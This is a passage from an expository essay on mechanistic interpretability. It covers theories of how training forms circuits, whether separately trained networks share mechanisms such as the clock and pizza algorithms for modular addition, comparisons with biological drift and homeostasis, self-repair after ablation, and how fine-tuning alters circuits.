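*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) derives the waves in modular addition from a general principle. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. A network could increase it by making its weights larger, so theorists fix the overall size of the weights and ask which network has the largest margin on its worst example. They have proved that, under certain conditions, training leads towards such a network. For modular addition, each hidden unit of this network uses a single frequency, and together the units use every frequency.

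*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of k numbers modulo p. It guarantees that the best network uses every frequency if the hidden layer has at least

2^(2k−1) × (p − 1)/2

units. For four numbers modulo 47, that is 128 × 23 = 2,944, and the weights of a trained network of this size agreed with the theorem.

For two numbers modulo 113, the formula gives 8 × 56 = 448 units. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had 512, more than enough for all 56 frequencies, but it relied on only five. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns a simpler network without attention and measures the size of the weights differently from ordinary weight decay. Nanda and colleagues also held back most of the sums during training. The theorem is consistent with their finding that most units use a single frequency, but it doesn't explain why this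 network used so few frequencies overall.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes the training of a two-layer network that squares its units' inputs. The frequencies appear one after another, much like the modes of a deep linear network. But each number is represented by a copy of one waveform, shifted by that number of places, whereas Nanda and colleagues used arbitrary symbols. In one experiment the waveform combines three waves of different strengths, so the data, unlike arbitrary symbols, already contain the frequencies and favour some over others.

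In both cases theorists derived a mechanism that researchers had already found. Newton likewise derived Kepler's laws, which were already known, but Edmond Halley then used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. A comparable success for learning mechanics would be to derive an unknown mechanism that researchers later find in a trained network.

### Mechanisms with a history

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra warns against explaining a network from its final state alone. She gives the example of Europeans who believed for centuries that a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it was in, and that the bird gladly fed her guest. They didn't know how cuckoos evolved, so they didn't see that the bird was a victim. A structure in a network may be misread in the same way. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it did a job early in training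 and no longer does, or it may be a side effect of training that never did anything.

In an example from Saphra's own work, her team fine-tuned text classifiers with different seeds and found that they fell into groups that handled new examples differently. The final models alone could not show whether one group was just an earlier stage of another, so the researchers looked at copies saved during training. They found that models near the centre of a group became more firmly attached to it, though some others moved to a better group.

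In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), she said that people who don't understand a model's origins don't understand why anything in it works. That seems too strong. Researchers showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku used an intermediate step by replacing its representation of Texas with that of California, and they didn't need to know when the model had learned that step. She is more moderate in her essay, where she accepts that researchers can establish some simple claims from a finished model and says that causal claims require interventions.

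Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened during training itself. The team, which included Saphra, studied language models that learn by filling in hidden words. Some attention heads in these models come to follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. This structure appears in a short burst, and grammatical abilities follow. As with the barometer and the storm, the order of events doesn't prove that one causes the other. The researchers therefore trained models with an altered loss:

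L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L₀ is the ordinary loss. The sum covers every pair of words with a direct grammatical link, and γ measures how strongly the two words attend to each other. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ encourages it.

Suppressing the structure kept the models from developing normal grammatical abilities, but suppressing it for a short time improved the final model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for those abilities and competes with other useful ways of processing text. Ablating heads in a finished model would show only whether the model still needs them. The experiment needed no general theory of learning, though it doesn't fully meet Woodward's standard, because penalizing attention between related words may also interfere with whatever else that attention does.

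Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a wider shift from analysing finished models to following them through training. One branch of this research uses singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, which concerns an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they fit the data. For each region of settings, it gives a quantity called the free energy:

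F ≈ nL + c ln n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the lowest loss in the region, and c measures the region's complexity. The more ways there are to change the weights without affecting the loss, the smaller c is. The learner favours the region with the lowest F.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and a c of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.28 and a c of 50. With 10,000 examples, F is about 3,092 for the simple solution and 3,261 for the complex one, so the learner favours the simple solution. With 50,000 examples, F is about 15,108 and 14,541, so it favours the complex one. The preference switches at around 20,000 examples. Switches like this might explain why networks develop in stages.

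Gradient descent does not weigh all possible settings, so it is an open question how far this applies to real training. In 2025 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked an estimate of c while training two small transformers. They could divide training into periods by how the estimate changed, and these changes coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. This suggests a link but doesn't show that one causes the other. Researchers can also find hidden development without singular learning theory. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that small transformers often learn part of a solution while their loss hardly moves, and that learning where to attend holds them back.

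### What would still need inspection

Even a successful learning mechanics would answer only some of the questions about why a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It would be best at explaining why training produced a network that can do this. It might show, for example, how much text and how large a model it takes before the network develops general machinery for capitals instead of storing each one separately. Since Simon and colleagues aim to predict average cases, the answer would describe what usually happens, and a particular training run could still turn out differently.

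A theory would help less in explaining how the trained network finds the capital. It could narrow the choice between rival explanations by justifying assumptions that researchers now take largely on trust, such as that features are directions in the activations or that a circuit occupies only a few components. This would help with the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues describe about which maps to allow. But the random seed can determine which frequencies a network uses, and it may also determine which attention heads perform a task, so researchers would still have to examine each trained network.

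Explaining a single output depends even more on inspecting the model. If the prompt has already named the capital, a theory might explain why the model has both a mechanism for looking up the capital and induction heads that can copy it from the prompt, but researchers would have to trace the activations to find out which produced "Paris".

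## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same mechanisms?

If researchers have to inspect trained networks one by one, the value of their work depends on whether a mechanism they find in one network also exists in others. Biologists can often count on species sharing a mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley measured nerve impulses in a squid, but their model also describes impulses in frogs and people when its parameters are changed. An explanation of one neural network may not apply to others as easily.

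### Why organisms share mechanisms

Organisms share many mechanisms because they inherited them from a common ancestor. For example, every known cell makes its proteins with ribosomes. Other similarities come from convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions because they face similar demands. Octopuses and humans both have a lens that focuses an image on a retina, although their last common ancestor probably had little more than light-sensitive patches. But the details differ. In humans, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap that causes a blind spot, while in octopuses they leave from the back.

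The philosopher John Beatty argued in 1995 that a general statement about living things either follows from mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes something that evolution happened to produce. He called this the evolutionary contingency thesis. Mendel's rule is of the second kind, so further evolution could undo it. Beatty also claimed that evolution can produce different results from the same starting point and under the same selection pressures, because it matters which mutations occur and in what order. He concluded that biology has no laws of its own. On Mitchell's scales, such rules could still count as laws of limited stability.

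Even a mechanism that all members of a species share can have very different settings. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed this in 2004 by simulating a small circuit that moves stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Its neurons fire in a repeating, fixed order. The researchers used a simplified model with three cells and tested 20,250,000 combinations of cell properties and connection strengths. About 20% produced the right general kind of rhythm, and about 2.2%, or about 450,000, also matched the timing measured in real lobsters. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms but very different cell properties and connection strengths.

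All the successful versions used the same three types of cell, so on a coarse description they share a mechanism. But someone who had measured every connection in one lobster couldn't assume that the next lobster had the same values. (Living neurons can also adjust such values through homeostasis, which the simulated ones could not.)

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life to see whether the same animals would appear again. Nobody can do that, but anyone with enough computing power can train the same network twice and check whether the same mechanisms appear.

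### What it means for two networks to be alike

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, who traced the curve detectors in InceptionV1, proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form in many different networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters in practice. If the hypothesis is largely true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it for each new model. It makes little sense to spend months on the details of one model if every model has different circuits.

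The hypothesis can be true in one sense and false in another. In Gurnee and colleagues' terms, two networks share a function if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and an algorithm if they also compute those outputs by the same steps. They share a representation if their activations contain similar information, and a component if an individual unit or head in one does the same job as one in the other.

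Two networks can use the same algorithm but implement it differently. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with different seeds apparently share an algorithm but use different frequencies, so a unit in one may have no exact counterpart in another. The lobster circuits differ in much the same way.

### Clock and pizza

Researchers have compared algorithms most closely in networks that do modular addition. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described is now called the clock, because it adds two angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

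Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The pizza then takes the midpoint between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. Here are four pairs on an ordinary clock face that add up to 4, with the midpoint's distance from the centre given as a fraction of the radius:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 2 o'clock | 0.50 |
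| 6 and 10 | 8 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | None | 0 |

All four midpoints lie on the line through the centre from 2 to 8. For pairs that add up to 5, the line is rotated slightly further. A network can therefore compute the sum from which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. This doesn't work for 5 and 11, because the midpoint of every opposite pair is the centre, whatever the sum. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause a similar problem. Networks largely avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

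For a single frequency k, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor in the pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The clock requires multiplication, but the pizza requires only absolute values, which two ordinary units can compute together, as in the small network that drops minus signs.

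Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that every position always had the same weight. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. Its accuracy also fell to zero when the two inputs were certain distances apart, as the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary transformer's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

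The researchers then trained many networks with attention set at different points between fixed and ordinary. Most networks closer to fixed attention used the pizza algorithm and most closer to ordinary attention used the clock, with a sharp switch between the two. In wider networks, the switch occurred closer to ordinary attention. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

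This comparison leaves out most of the networks, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers had numbers arranged closely enough in circles to count as circular. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, describes the circle as a robust regularity and cites seven studies in support, including Zhong and colleagues' own. The strict cut-off may explain part of the difference.

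Where the circle does appear, the task seems to cause it. Neural collapse would have placed the 59 answers equally far apart, which takes 58 dimensions. A circle takes two dimensions and keeps neighbouring numbers next to each other.

### Can one algorithm cover both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers from 0 to 14 that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. Of these, only 14 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

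A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up like this, but a unit tuned to one frequency does something similar. It is active only for a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, so it narrows the answer down to that group. Another frequency orders the numbers differently and so gives a different group. With enough frequencies, only the right answer belongs to every group. On this account, the clock and the pizza are different ways of working out the groups.

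McCracken and colleagues also calculate how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random for modulus n, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.86, so four frequencies are enough. For a modulus 10,000 times as large, twelve are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. With the composite modulus 66, networks more often used frequencies that gave exact groups, as expected if they approximate the theorem.

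This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but the shared algorithm is a loose template. McCracken and colleagues say that two programs can follow the same abstract algorithm and differ a great deal in their details. They also found a difference they can't explain. Networks with a single hidden layer that receive the numbers directly use about half as many frequencies as the modulus (29 for modulus 59). Networks that have an extra layer or can learn their own encoding of the numbers use only a handful.

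A follow-up from largely the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and claims that the clock, as first described, does not occur naturally in practice. The team grouped all units with the same frequency and looked at the combined pattern of their inputs, instead of studying units individually. This pattern was the pizza's disc in networks with fixed attention, in networks with ordinary attention, and even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. A design that keeps the two numbers apart instead of adding their encodings produced a doughnut-shaped surface, but flattening that surface in a particular way gives the disc.

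I would not treat the earlier distinction as refuted, because Zhong and colleagues' clearest evidence came from the final scores. The score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in their pizza network and much less in their clock network. The two networks could process the numbers the same way at first and differently later. The common template may be enough for someone who only wants to know how networks add, but predicting which sums will fail when a circle is damaged requires the finer description. The dispute over networks that combine permutations similarly ended with an account that covered both sides' observations.

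### How many units recur

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether individual units recur across language models, which is the most demanding kind of sameness. They used five versions of GPT-2 with the same design and training data but different random seeds. If units don't recur under these conditions, they are unlikely to recur between models that differ in more than their seeds.

They ran 100 million tokens through the models. For each unit in one model, they found the unit in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. With many thousands of candidates, the best match will always look fairly similar by chance, so they subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the units of each layer. They called a unit universal if the remaining correlation, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5.

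About 1.3% of units passed the cut-off of 0.5 in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and in Pythia 160M, and 4.2% passed in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary. The result doesn't depend much on which models they compared, though, because a unit with a close match in one model usually had a close match in all of them.

Most of the universal units they examined had a clear role. Some respond to a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current word, and some to medical texts. One makes the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050, usually a year. Universal units activate less often than others but occasionally very strongly, as one would expect of units that each respond to only one thing.

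Two models can spread the same feature over different units, so the low percentages don't show that the models have few features in common. The shared units may also have a disproportionate effect on the models' predictions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating universal units changed the predictions, while ablating all the others changed them very little. This result is surprisingly strong given how few units are universal, and it would be worth repeating on other models.

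Larger components seem to recur more reliably. Gurnee and colleagues cite work that found induction heads in a range of language models, as well as successor heads, which turn one item in a series into the next, such as Monday into Tuesday. Curve detectors recur in vision models. A researcher who finds an induction head in one model therefore has good reason to look for the same type of component in another, but can't infer its layer or head number.

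### Do representations converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much bolder claim that as networks become larger and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that we perceive only shadows of a more fundamental reality. Pictures and texts would be different shadows of the same world.

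Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether the same things have similar activations in both. Suppose we list the ten pictures whose activations are closest to those for a photograph of a beagle, first in one network and then in the other. If six pictures are on both lists, the score for that photograph is 0.6. The score for the two networks is the average over many photographs.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more alike than those that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures a vision model represented as similar.

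Huh and colleagues suggest, among other reasons for the similarity, that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, so networks that learn more tasks have less room to differ. Large networks are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution, whereas small ones may end up with different compromises. But people write about much of what they photograph, and most of these models learned from material on the internet, so similar training data could make networks alike without bringing them closer to reality. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is also limited because different sources carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

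The evidence also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common measures rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. One reason is width, because some apparent agreement arises by chance when each activation consists of thousands of numbers and there are only about a thousand examples. Another is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to produce a close match by chance.

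To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that the picture of a beagle might go with a caption about a bridge, and recalculated the scores. They did this many times and counted only similarity above a high threshold set by the shuffled scores:

calibrated score = (s − t)/(1 − t)

Here s is the original score and t is the threshold. The calibrated score is zero if s is below t. For example, an original score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

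They then measured how closely each kind of similarity to vision models was correlated with a language model's ability, using 204 pairs of models:

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Which examples are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

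As models become more capable, their representations increasingly place the same things near each other. Gröger and colleagues found no such agreement in the distances between those neighbours. They describe their result as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis and name the weaker version after Aristotle.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this contrast is hard to interpret because the measures differ in two ways, either of which could be responsible. The measures that lost their trend use the whole set of examples and compare degrees of similarity, while the one that kept it uses small neighbourhoods and compares only which examples are in them. Even networks that differ only in their random seeds have measurably different representations, according to research cited in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026).

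Finding that two models have similar neighbours would still be useful for studying mechanisms, since it suggests that the models distinguish similar things, but it doesn't show that they process them in the same way. If Zhong and colleagues are right, a clock network and a pizza network can begin with the same circle of numbers and use it differently.

### Circuits that brains also have

A circuit found in both brains and artificial networks is a striking case of convergence, because the two have separate origins and are made of very different materials. For example, some units in the early layers of many vision networks respond to edges at particular angles, as do cells in animals' visual systems.

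Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, review a case in which the resemblance extends to the mechanism. An animal can keep track of where it is, even in the dark, by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. In one part of a fly's brain, cells that represent directions form a ring, and a patch of activity on the ring marks the direction the fly is facing. Nearby cells sustain the patch, more distant ones stop it from spreading, and signals about turning move it around the ring. A circuit in the mammalian brain works on similar principles to track position. According to Whittington and Dorrell, artificial networks trained to do path integration learn the same kind of circuit.

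One argument is that a few constraints explain much of the likeness between brains and artificial networks. Brain cells can't fire at negative rates, and they use energy to fire and to maintain strong connections. Many artificial networks have similar constraints, because their units turn negative sums into zero and weight decay discourages large weights. Under these constraints, it is often most efficient for each cell to represent one thing, which makes individual cells easier to interpret.

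A network's design can also affect which mechanism it learns for a task, as with the clock and the pizza. On tasks that require remembering a sequence, networks whose activity feeds back into itself learn circuits like those in the prefrontal cortex. When these networks also have a separate memory store, they learn circuits like those in and around the hippocampus.

A small change in the data can also change which mechanism a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a version of "exclusive or" with a third input that also reveals the answer. When the third input differs a lot between the two answers, networks rely on it and need only two units. When the difference is small, they use four units, one for each combination of the other two inputs.

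Whittington and Dorrell say that their general argument is far from proven. The best examples come from tasks like path integration, where researchers already know what the circuit has to calculate. For vision, researchers often don't know what algorithm the brain uses, so they can't establish whether a network shares it.

### Networks with a common ancestor

Researchers who move from one language model to another trained from scratch can reasonably expect to find familiar types of component, and representations that place many of the same inputs close together, but they shouldn't expect most individual units to match. The evidence for shared algorithms comes mainly from small tasks, and even there, whether two networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail one includes in the algorithm.

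Separately trained networks may share a design and training data, but none inherits weights from another, so their similarities have to come from similar conditions. Beatty's stronger claim seems to apply to some of their mechanisms, since a different random seed is enough to change the frequencies a network uses for addition. Other mechanisms, such as induction heads, form under a wide range of conditions and depend much less on chance.

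If a hospital and a law firm each fine-tune the same language model, however, both new models start with all of its weights, so any induction head they share may be inherited. A shared unit that does something odd and unnecessary may be inherited too, just as related animals can share a trait that is no longer useful.

Researchers who find the same circuit in ten models fine-tuned from one base model have seen only one case of the circuit forming. Biologists similarly count the eyes of humans and chimpanzees as one case of the eye evolving, because both species inherited them from a common ancestor. To find out whether the circuit would form again, researchers need models trained from scratch. A shared base does make the circuit easier to find, because researchers who know where it was in the base model can look in the same place in each fine-tuned model.

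## Do mechanisms in a network persist as they do in an organism?

After fine-tuning, a circuit may no longer be where it was in the base model. Physiologists rarely have this problem. If someone's gut absorbed sugar in a certain way in March, it will almost certainly do so in June, although hardly any of the cells that lined it in March are still alive. The explanation stays true because the body actively maintains the mechanism. A trained network does no such maintenance, so how long its mechanisms last depends on what people do to it.

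### How a body keeps a mechanism going

Most proteins in a neuron last for days or weeks, but the neuron may last for eighty years. The cell keeps breaking down old proteins and making new ones, and it repairs damage to the DNA that specifies them. The mechanism of the nerve impulse therefore lasts many times longer than the individual ion channels that carry it.

The cell also needs suitable numbers of each kind of channel. It relies partly on homeostasis, which pushes a quantity back towards a target when it drifts away, as sweating does for body temperature. In 1994 Gina Turrigiano, Larry Abbott and Eve Marder showed that neurons regulate their own excitability. Neurons from the lobster's stomach circuit fire in bursts when they receive their usual input. Isolated in a dish, they fired steadily at first, but after a long time they began to burst without that input. Rhythmic stimulation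 reversed the change, and the reversal depended on a rise in calcium inside the cell. Calcium enters neurons when they are active, so its level can serve as a measure of activity.

A simple model of such regulation is

τ dg/dt = C* − C

where C is the calcium level, C* is its target, g is the cell's excitability and τ sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the calcium level equals the excitability multiplied by the strength of the input. With a target of 10 and an input of strength 2, excitability settles at 5. If the input halves, calcium drops to 5, so excitability rises until it reaches 10 and calcium is back on target. The rule would also make up for lost channels, because it responds to the shortfall in calcium, whatever caused it.

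Some compensation doesn't depend on activity. In 2003 Jason MacLean and colleagues made lobster neurons produce extra channels of a type that reduces their firing. The neurons also increased an opposing current, so their firing hardly changed. The increase occurred even when the extra channels were defective and carried no current, so it can't have been a response to a change in firing.

Bodies also have more than one way to do many things. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) called this degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. They distinguished it from redundancy, where the parts are identical. For example, mice without myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, live and exercise fairly normally, in part because their hearts grow more small blood vessels.

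Edelman and Gally argued that natural selection both requires degeneracy and produces it. Selection also preserves mechanisms in a way that no individual body can. An animal whose heart fails early leaves few descendants, so mutations that impair the heart tend to disappear from the population.

### The same behaviour from different neurons

Even so, a neuron doesn't always keep the same role. In a 2017 study, Laura Driscoll and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze, where patterns on the walls showed whether to turn left or right. Once the mice had learned the task, the researchers recorded neurons in the parietal cortex through a microscope for a month, during which the mice continued to perform just as well. On any one day, the relation between a neuron's activity and the task was mostly stable. For example, a neuron's activity might peak at one point in the maze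 before left turns. Over weeks, these relations changed a great deal, and different neurons came to carry the information about where the mouse was and which way it should turn.

Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Yaniv Ziv and colleagues had measured something similar in 2013 by following thousands of cells in the hippocampus as mice explored a familiar place. Only 15% to 25% of the cells that represented the place on one day also did so on another. The shared cells still responded to the same locations, and the researchers could work out where a mouse was from those cells alone, even weeks later.

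A description of what each neuron does can therefore go out of date while a description of the whole population remains true. Nobody is sure why drift happens, but it may be a side effect of learning other things or of the constant replacement of connections.

### Stored networks

The weights of a language model normally stay fixed after a company releases it. They don't wear out, and anyone with the file can copy them exactly. If a memory chip corrupts a few of them, error-correcting hardware or a fresh copy restores them, so the maintenance happens outside the network. The network itself has nothing like the calcium rule. If an input with a weight of 5 drops from 2 to 1, its contribution to the unit drops from 10 to 5, and the weight doesn't change to compensate.

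A stored network can also become wrong without any change in its mechanisms. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. A model trained in 2021 then frozen would still answer "Nur-Sultan", using the same mechanisms that once gave the correct answer.

Some artificial networks do restore their activity. A Hopfield network stores patterns as stable states of the whole network, and its units keep updating one another until the activity settles (Dehghani 2026, *Memory as an Energy Landscape*). In one of Dehghani's simulations, a network of 400 units storing 18 patterns completely recovered a stored pattern after 28% of the units were flipped. The network can also tolerate damage to a few units, because no single unit holds a memory. But it restores only its activity and does not repair damaged connections.

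### Ablation and self-repair

In the indirect-object circuit, backup heads take over copying names when researchers ablate the heads that normally do it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer, meaning all the heads at that depth, with its output on other prompts.

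Researchers ablated individual layers of a language model. They measured how much each layer had added to the score of the model's answer, and how far the score fell once later layers had responded to the ablation. We would expect the fall to be at least as large as the layer's own contribution, since the later layers also lose whatever information it gave them. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller. In one example, when they ablated layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

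Part of the recovery occurred without a replacement. Late ordinary layers tend to lower the score of the leading answer, and they lower it less when an earlier layer has stopped raising it. Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to the score and an ordinary layer responds by subtracting 0.7. If we ablate the attention layer, the subtraction stops too, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no other layer has replaced the attention layer. Together, replacement and reduced subtraction restored about 70% of the lost score across the middle layers, where both effects were strongest.

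In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and very uneven. A model might compensate almost fully for the loss of a head at one word and hardly at all for the same head at the next. Sometimes the right answer even scored higher after the ablation.

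Layer normalisation explains part of this self-repair. Before computing its final scores, a language model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the score grow. Suppose the right answer has a score of 15, of which a head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the divisor about 2% smaller. The remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Normalisation has offset more than half of the loss, with no change in what the other components do. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they warn repeatedly that the estimate is noisy.

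They also found that a few units often account for much of the remaining repair, but the units vary from one prompt to another. When they examined the repair of one head in one model, no unit ranked among the ten most important on more than 16% of the words.

The backup heads apparently play a role even without ablation, since on a wider range of text they sometimes copy names in the intact network. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components improve the activations they receive where they can. A later head can then supply the name if an earlier head hasn't, but otherwise has little to add. They present this as speculation and mention evidence against it. For example, induction heads don't seem to be replaceable in this way.

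Later research suggests that layers correct one another all the time. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between what successive layers add to the activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for two contributions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of the seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and could be as low as −0.4. If two contributions are equally large, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction grew or shrank with it.

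Ablating a layer in such a model would therefore also stop the next layer's correction, which could look like repair. But this can't explain every case, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, the family in which researchers first noticed backup heads.

Self-repair in a language model differs from recovery in a body, even when the amount of recovery is similar. After someone donates a kidney, the remaining one enlarges, and the donor usually regains about two-thirds of the original filtering capacity. This is a lasting change in the tissue. When a component of a language model is ablated, no weight changes in response, and the compensation has to happen again on every run. It is also unclear whether self-repair has a purpose. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network.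 But self-repair also occurs in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues, who found this, wonder whether training sometimes breaks components, which would make robustness useful, but they stress that this is a conjecture. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose and now think much of it may be a by-product.

An ablation can make an important component look unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think this problem is manageable when the aim is only to find which parts belong to a circuit, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and repair is seldom complete. The problem is more serious for claims about how much each part contributes.

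### What training maintains

A network in training has something like homeostasis. If a useful function weakens, the loss rises and the gradient pushes some part of the network to restore it. Engineers use this when they compress networks. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues removed about 89% of the weights of AlexNet, an image model, and recovered its original accuracy by training the remaining weights.

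The parts of a network that perform a function may change during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four simple tasks, including the indirect-object task, as the Pythia language models were trained. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, and its developers saved 154 copies of it over that period. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the time the models learned the indirect-object task or just before.

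After that, performance on the tasks mostly held steady, but individual heads gained and lost roles. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role late in training, just as a head six layers later was taking it up.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each of its steps mattered. For example, they ablated the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers and compared the damage with that from ablating the influence of every earlier head that could affect the name movers. The results stayed stable once the circuit had formed. The heads that directly produce the answer accounted for over 70% of the effect in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A diagram of the smallest of these models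 at 10 billion tokens would have included a name mover that later lost the role, but its description of the algorithm would have remained correct.

This looks a lot like representational drift, and it also supports the advice to describe a mechanism at the level where it is stable. But the evidence is narrow. The tasks were simple enough for small models, all the models came from one family, and the researchers checked the stability of the algorithm only for the indirect-object task. They expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

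### What fine-tuning does to a mechanism

Fine-tuning continues to correct the network, but the loss now measures performance only on the new data. Suppose an old task requires two weights to add up to 4, and both are 2. A new task requires the first weight to be 0. Fine-tuning on the new task alone moves the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 2, so the old task fails. If fine-tuning also includes some of the old examples, the second weight moves to 4 and both tasks succeed. The old function survives with different weights because the loss still depends on it.

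Networks can quickly lose old abilities when they learn new ones. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add 1 to other numbers. When they then trained it to add 2, it soon forgot how to add 1. This is called catastrophic forgetting. People also forget, but learning to add 2 doesn't make them unable to add 1.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, and sometimes it strengthens an existing mechanism. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects in boxes. The model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on for seven boxes, then must complete "Box F contains the". The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. They then tested the same heads in three models that they or others had fine-tuned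 from Llama-7B, replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages.

| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone | Share recovered |
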